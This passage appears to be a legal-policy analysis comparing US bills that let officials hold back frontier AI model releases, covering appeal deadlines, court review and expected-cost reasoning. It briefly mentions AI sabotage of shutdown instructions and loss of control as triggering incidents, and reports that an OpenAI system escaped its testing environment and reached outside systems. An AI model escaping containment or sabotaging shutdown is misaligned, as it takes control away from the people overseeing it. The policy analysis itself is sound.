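The bill might also apply to informal pressure, because it covers "any action" with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release. That could include a request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6. But the developer would again need evidence of the government's reason, and a company that had agreed to wait might not want to sue.

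### Two other bills before Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, would give similar emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. As of June 2026, the latest action listed for the Senate bill in Legisletter's *S. 2938* was its referral to a committee in September 2025.

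| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can keep a model off the market | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Failure to take part in government testing |
| Internal appeal | Hearing, with a decision in 30 days | Reconsideration, with a decision in 5 days | None |
| If officials do not answer the appeal | The provisional order ends by day 45 | The appeal fails | Not applicable |
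| Time limit on the restriction | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None | None |
| Court | District court in Washington, D.C. | D.C. Circuit | None named |

#### Fast access to court, but no end date

Under the Kill Switch bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company would have a decision within about a week. The company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to seek reconsideration first.

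A company can reach a judge much sooner this way than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order doesn't expire and the court doesn't have to expedite the case. At the D.C. Circuit's median pace for agency cases, the company would wait 520 days for a ruling. To keep a model off the market that long under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to renew a final order five times, with a new finding each time.

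The Kill Switch bill also does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, evidence or a hearing before the order takes effect. It sets no standard of review, so the court would probably apply the APA's usual tests. The bill requires the order to be "proportionate" to the incident, and the company's best argument might be that it was not.

These orders would mostly affect models already in use. The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident," such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a loss of control, or unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Incidents during structured testing would not count, so a bad test result alone could not stop a launch. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

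The exclusion for testing would cause disputes. In July, an OpenAI system got out of its testing environment and reached outside systems. A company in that position would argue that the incident happened during a test, and the government would answer that the test ended once the system got out.

#### A testing requirement without an appeal

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill forbids developers to release an advanced AI system unless they take part in the government's testing program and give the Energy Department whatever it requests, which may include the model's code, weights and training data. It does not create a power to order a hold. The penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day.

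The developer does not have to pass the tests, so on a literal reading it could release a model with alarming results as long as it had cooperated. It is less clear whether it could release the model before the tests were finished. The developer could argue that it had taken part by supplying everything the department requested. The department could reply that taking part means staying until the tests end, and could send another request for data. Most companies would wait rather than risk fines of that size.

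The bill sets no deadline for the tests and has no provision on appeals or court review. The department must give the developer a formal report, so the developer might be able to obtain one by suing over the delay. But because the bill sets no date for the report, the developer would have to show unreasonable delay under the TRAC factors, and a few months would probably not be enough. A written decision that the developer had failed to comply would be easier to challenge under the APA.

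#### An earlier permit proposal

Some advocates wanted a stricter system before any of these bills existed. *Model Legislation* (2024), from the Washington research organization Center for AI Policy, proposed permits for advanced AI, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The center hoped congressional offices would use all or part of the text.

Under a permit system, a developer that overturns a refusal in court still has no permit. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem because developers can release models unless an order stops them.

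### Shorter deadlines and outside checks

Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes a new agency that would normally review a model for 30 days before release. The agency would have 72 hours to check a claim of an urgent threat and could then issue a temporary order, followed by a written determination within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, an independent party would have to validate the finding, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

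This would give a developer reasons it could challenge. The developer would receive them about 33 days after the government received a claim, compared with up to 45 days under the FRONTIER Act. The independent check may matter more than the time saved, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary base a provisional order on a rival's unverified report.

A 72-hour check is plausible because the agency would be testing one claim against results from its earlier review. The agency would still need far more staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing office, has roughly 30, according to Rasser. With so few people, short deadlines could lead to hasty findings or to the release of a dangerous model because the check was unfinished. He suggests protected funding and outside evaluators, but does not specify how closely courts should review the findings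 or when they could suspend an order.

The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models. It wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever law the government uses, including for open models. These requirements would be broader than subsection (l) of the FRONTIER Act, which officials could avoid by giving a different reason for a restriction.

The center also raises the possibility of letting Congress override a restriction. This would be too slow for a developer under a 30-day hold. Under the Constitution, Congress would ordinarily have to pass a law to cancel an order, and the President could veto it. A rule could instead end an order after a certain date unless Congress approved it. This would avoid the veto, but a developer might then be free to release a dangerous model because Congress failed to vote.

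### Whether litigation could free a dangerous model

After the events of 2026, it is easy to argue for strong court review. Officials may be wrong about a test, rely on a rival's complaint or want to punish a critic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issued the order would also decide the appeal. Officials would also be more likely to check their evidence first if they expected to explain it to a judge.

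The opposite worry is that a judge might suspend a justified order because the case was unlike earlier ones, the evidence was secret and the judge had only a few days to understand it. If an open model were released during the suspension, a government win on appeal would come too late to recall it. Lawsuits would also take up the time of the few government experts who could otherwise be testing other models.

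Judges would find it hard to weigh the expected damage from a release against the cost of a hold, because the result depends on the probability of damage, which the developer and the agency would dispute. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage over the next 30 days, and holding it back costs the developer $5 million a day. The expected damage is $10 million, while a 30-day hold costs $150 million. If the chance is 20%, the expected damage rises to $200 million and the hold is worth its cost. The example ignores deaths, and the $150 million overstates the cost to society because some of the developer's lost sales would go to its rivals.

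The FRONTIER Act deals with this worry by keeping most disputes out of court for up to 45 days. That is broader than necessary, because the risk comes from suspending a provisional order, not from letting a judge review it. Congress could allow review from the first day but permit a suspension only if the order was probably unlawful and the developer could withdraw the model again. For a hosted model, the judge could allow access for a few identified customers. For an open model, the order would stay in force until the court decided the case, which it would have to do by a fixed date.
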